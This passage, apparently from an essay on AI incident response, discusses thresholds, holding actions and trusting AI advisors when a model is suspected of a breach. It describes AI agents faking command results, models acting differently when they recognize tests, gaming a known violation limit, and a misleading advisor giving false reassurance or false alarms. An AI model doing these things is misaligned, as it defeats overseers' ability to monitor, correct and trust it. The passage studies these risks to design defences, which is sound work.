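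An AI that recognizes the tests might behave differently in a real emergency. The staff can prevent this by saving the tested code and running it themselves, so that the AI writes nothing new during the emergency. They should also keep a copy of the logs where the suspect model can't change them, because even a tested query gives the wrong answer if it runs on a false log. In the Hugging Face incident, agents faked command results in about 7 percent of the transcripts, although Wijk and colleagues found only small and obvious cases.

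### Decide in advance what would be enough

The company could agree to suspend the model if the log contains more than ten violations involving more than one permission label. The staff can check that count in time and don't have to argue under pressure about what it means.

Such a rule can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose 10 of every 100 suspicious incidents are real breaches, and the rule suspends the model in nine of those and in 18 of the 90 harmless cases. Two-thirds of the suspensions are then mistakes. If a needless suspension does 2 units of harm and leaving a misbehaving model running does 10, the rule leads to 46 units of harm (18 × 2 + 1 × 10), compared with 100 for never suspending the model and 180 for always suspending it.

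Thresholds are hard to apply when the evidence reaches them and people don't want to act on it. Anthropic had set thresholds on test tasks below which it could easily rule out that a model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. The company then ruled this out based mainly on staff members' impressions of the model and a survey in which none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could do the whole job with current or near-future tools. That conclusion may well have been right, but it depended on the kind of judgment that a threshold is supposed to replace.

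Anthropic had also made a better commitment, to write a report on sabotage risks for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it could take that precaution without first settling such a difficult question. A company can do the same in an emergency by attaching an easy precaution to an early threshold and a more demanding one to a later threshold.

A model that knows the limit is ten violations could stop at nine. The company should keep the exact number out of documents the model can read and use more than one measure. People can exploit thresholds too, for instance by choosing a definition of "violation" that keeps the count low.

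### Buy time with a holding action

A holding action limits the damage while people find out more. In the running example, the staff could cut off the model's access to customer records for 12 hours but let it keep answering other requests. Suppose this does 0.3 units of harm to customers and prevents 5 units of harm if the breach is real. The cutoff is then worth doing if the chance of a real breach is above 6 percent. The staff need much less evidence for it than for a full suspension, which made sense only above 17 percent.

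OpenAI had a similar opportunity on June 27, when stopping the test would have interrupted research but no customer's service. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, the company now plans to alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem and to pause the work automatically if nobody resolves it. When people are unsure, someone would then have to justify continuing rather than stopping.

A holding action can end too early. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about before restarting its hacking tests on July 7, but the agents found another within days. The staff should write down what they must learn before restoring access. Otherwise, they may restore it just because nothing bad happened during the pause. They should also keep the evidence, as OpenAI did when it preserved the package store's files while taking the store offline, and later moved the main model involved, which it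 had used only for internal research, into restricted storage.

This arrangement does a lot of harm if false alarms are frequent. Twenty pauses a year at 0.3 units each would do 6 units of harm, so at least two of them would have to stop a real breach to make the policy worthwhile. An attacker, or an AI acting to disrupt the company, could also trigger pauses on purpose. The company can limit the harm by keeping each automatic pause short and requiring a person to confirm some evidence before extending it.

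Some actions only look reversible. The company can restore access to customer records tomorrow, but if a hospital needs those records to treat someone tonight, restoring access won't undo the harm.

### Let warnings count but not reassurance

Suppose the AI advisor says the breach is probably real, and the staff can't check its reasoning. Under the fourth arrangement, they can cut off the model's access because of that warning. But if the advisor says the breach is probably harmless, they aren't allowed to use that as a reason to leave access open or restore it.

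This rule sometimes wastes good information. Suppose the company sees 100 suspicious incidents, 25 of them real breaches, and would normally pause the model's access in all of them. An honest AI warns about 90 percent of the breaches and 20 percent of the harmless cases, and reassures the staff about the rest. If the staff skipped the pause whenever the AI reassured them, they would avoid 62.5 pauses on average but miss 2.5 breaches. With the same figures for harm, avoiding those pauses prevents 18.75 units of harm and missing those breaches causes 12.5, so trusting an honest AI's reassurance leaves the company slightly better off.

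A misleading AI could reassure the staff about all 100 cases. They would then save 30 units by skipping every pause but lose 125 to breaches, leaving them 95 units worse off than if they had paused every time. Trusting an honest AI would leave them about 6 units better off than pausing every time. The staff should therefore ignore reassurance if they think there is more than about a 6 percent chance that the AI is misleading them in this way.

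An AI could exploit the rule by raising false alarms, perhaps to shut down a competing system. Too many false alarms would also teach people to ignore real ones. An unchecked warning should therefore justify only a short, reversible pause. To extend the pause, the AI should have to point to something staff can check, such as a log entry that a wrong label wouldn't explain.

If the AI usually warns about breaches, the staff may also treat the absence of a warning as permission to continue. To follow the rule, they have to write down what they would do without the AI's opinion before they ask for it, and then change that plan only to make it more cautious.

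The rule also fails when neither choice is clearly cautious. Suppose the suspect model helps a hospital detect dangerous drug combinations. Leaving it on might expose patients' records, but switching it off might let a deadly prescription through, and no backup is available. If the staff could do little better than guess, they have a good reason to follow an AI advisor's judgment even though they can't check it, as long as the advisor has no connection to the suspect model and someone tested it on similar hard-to-check cases before the emergency.
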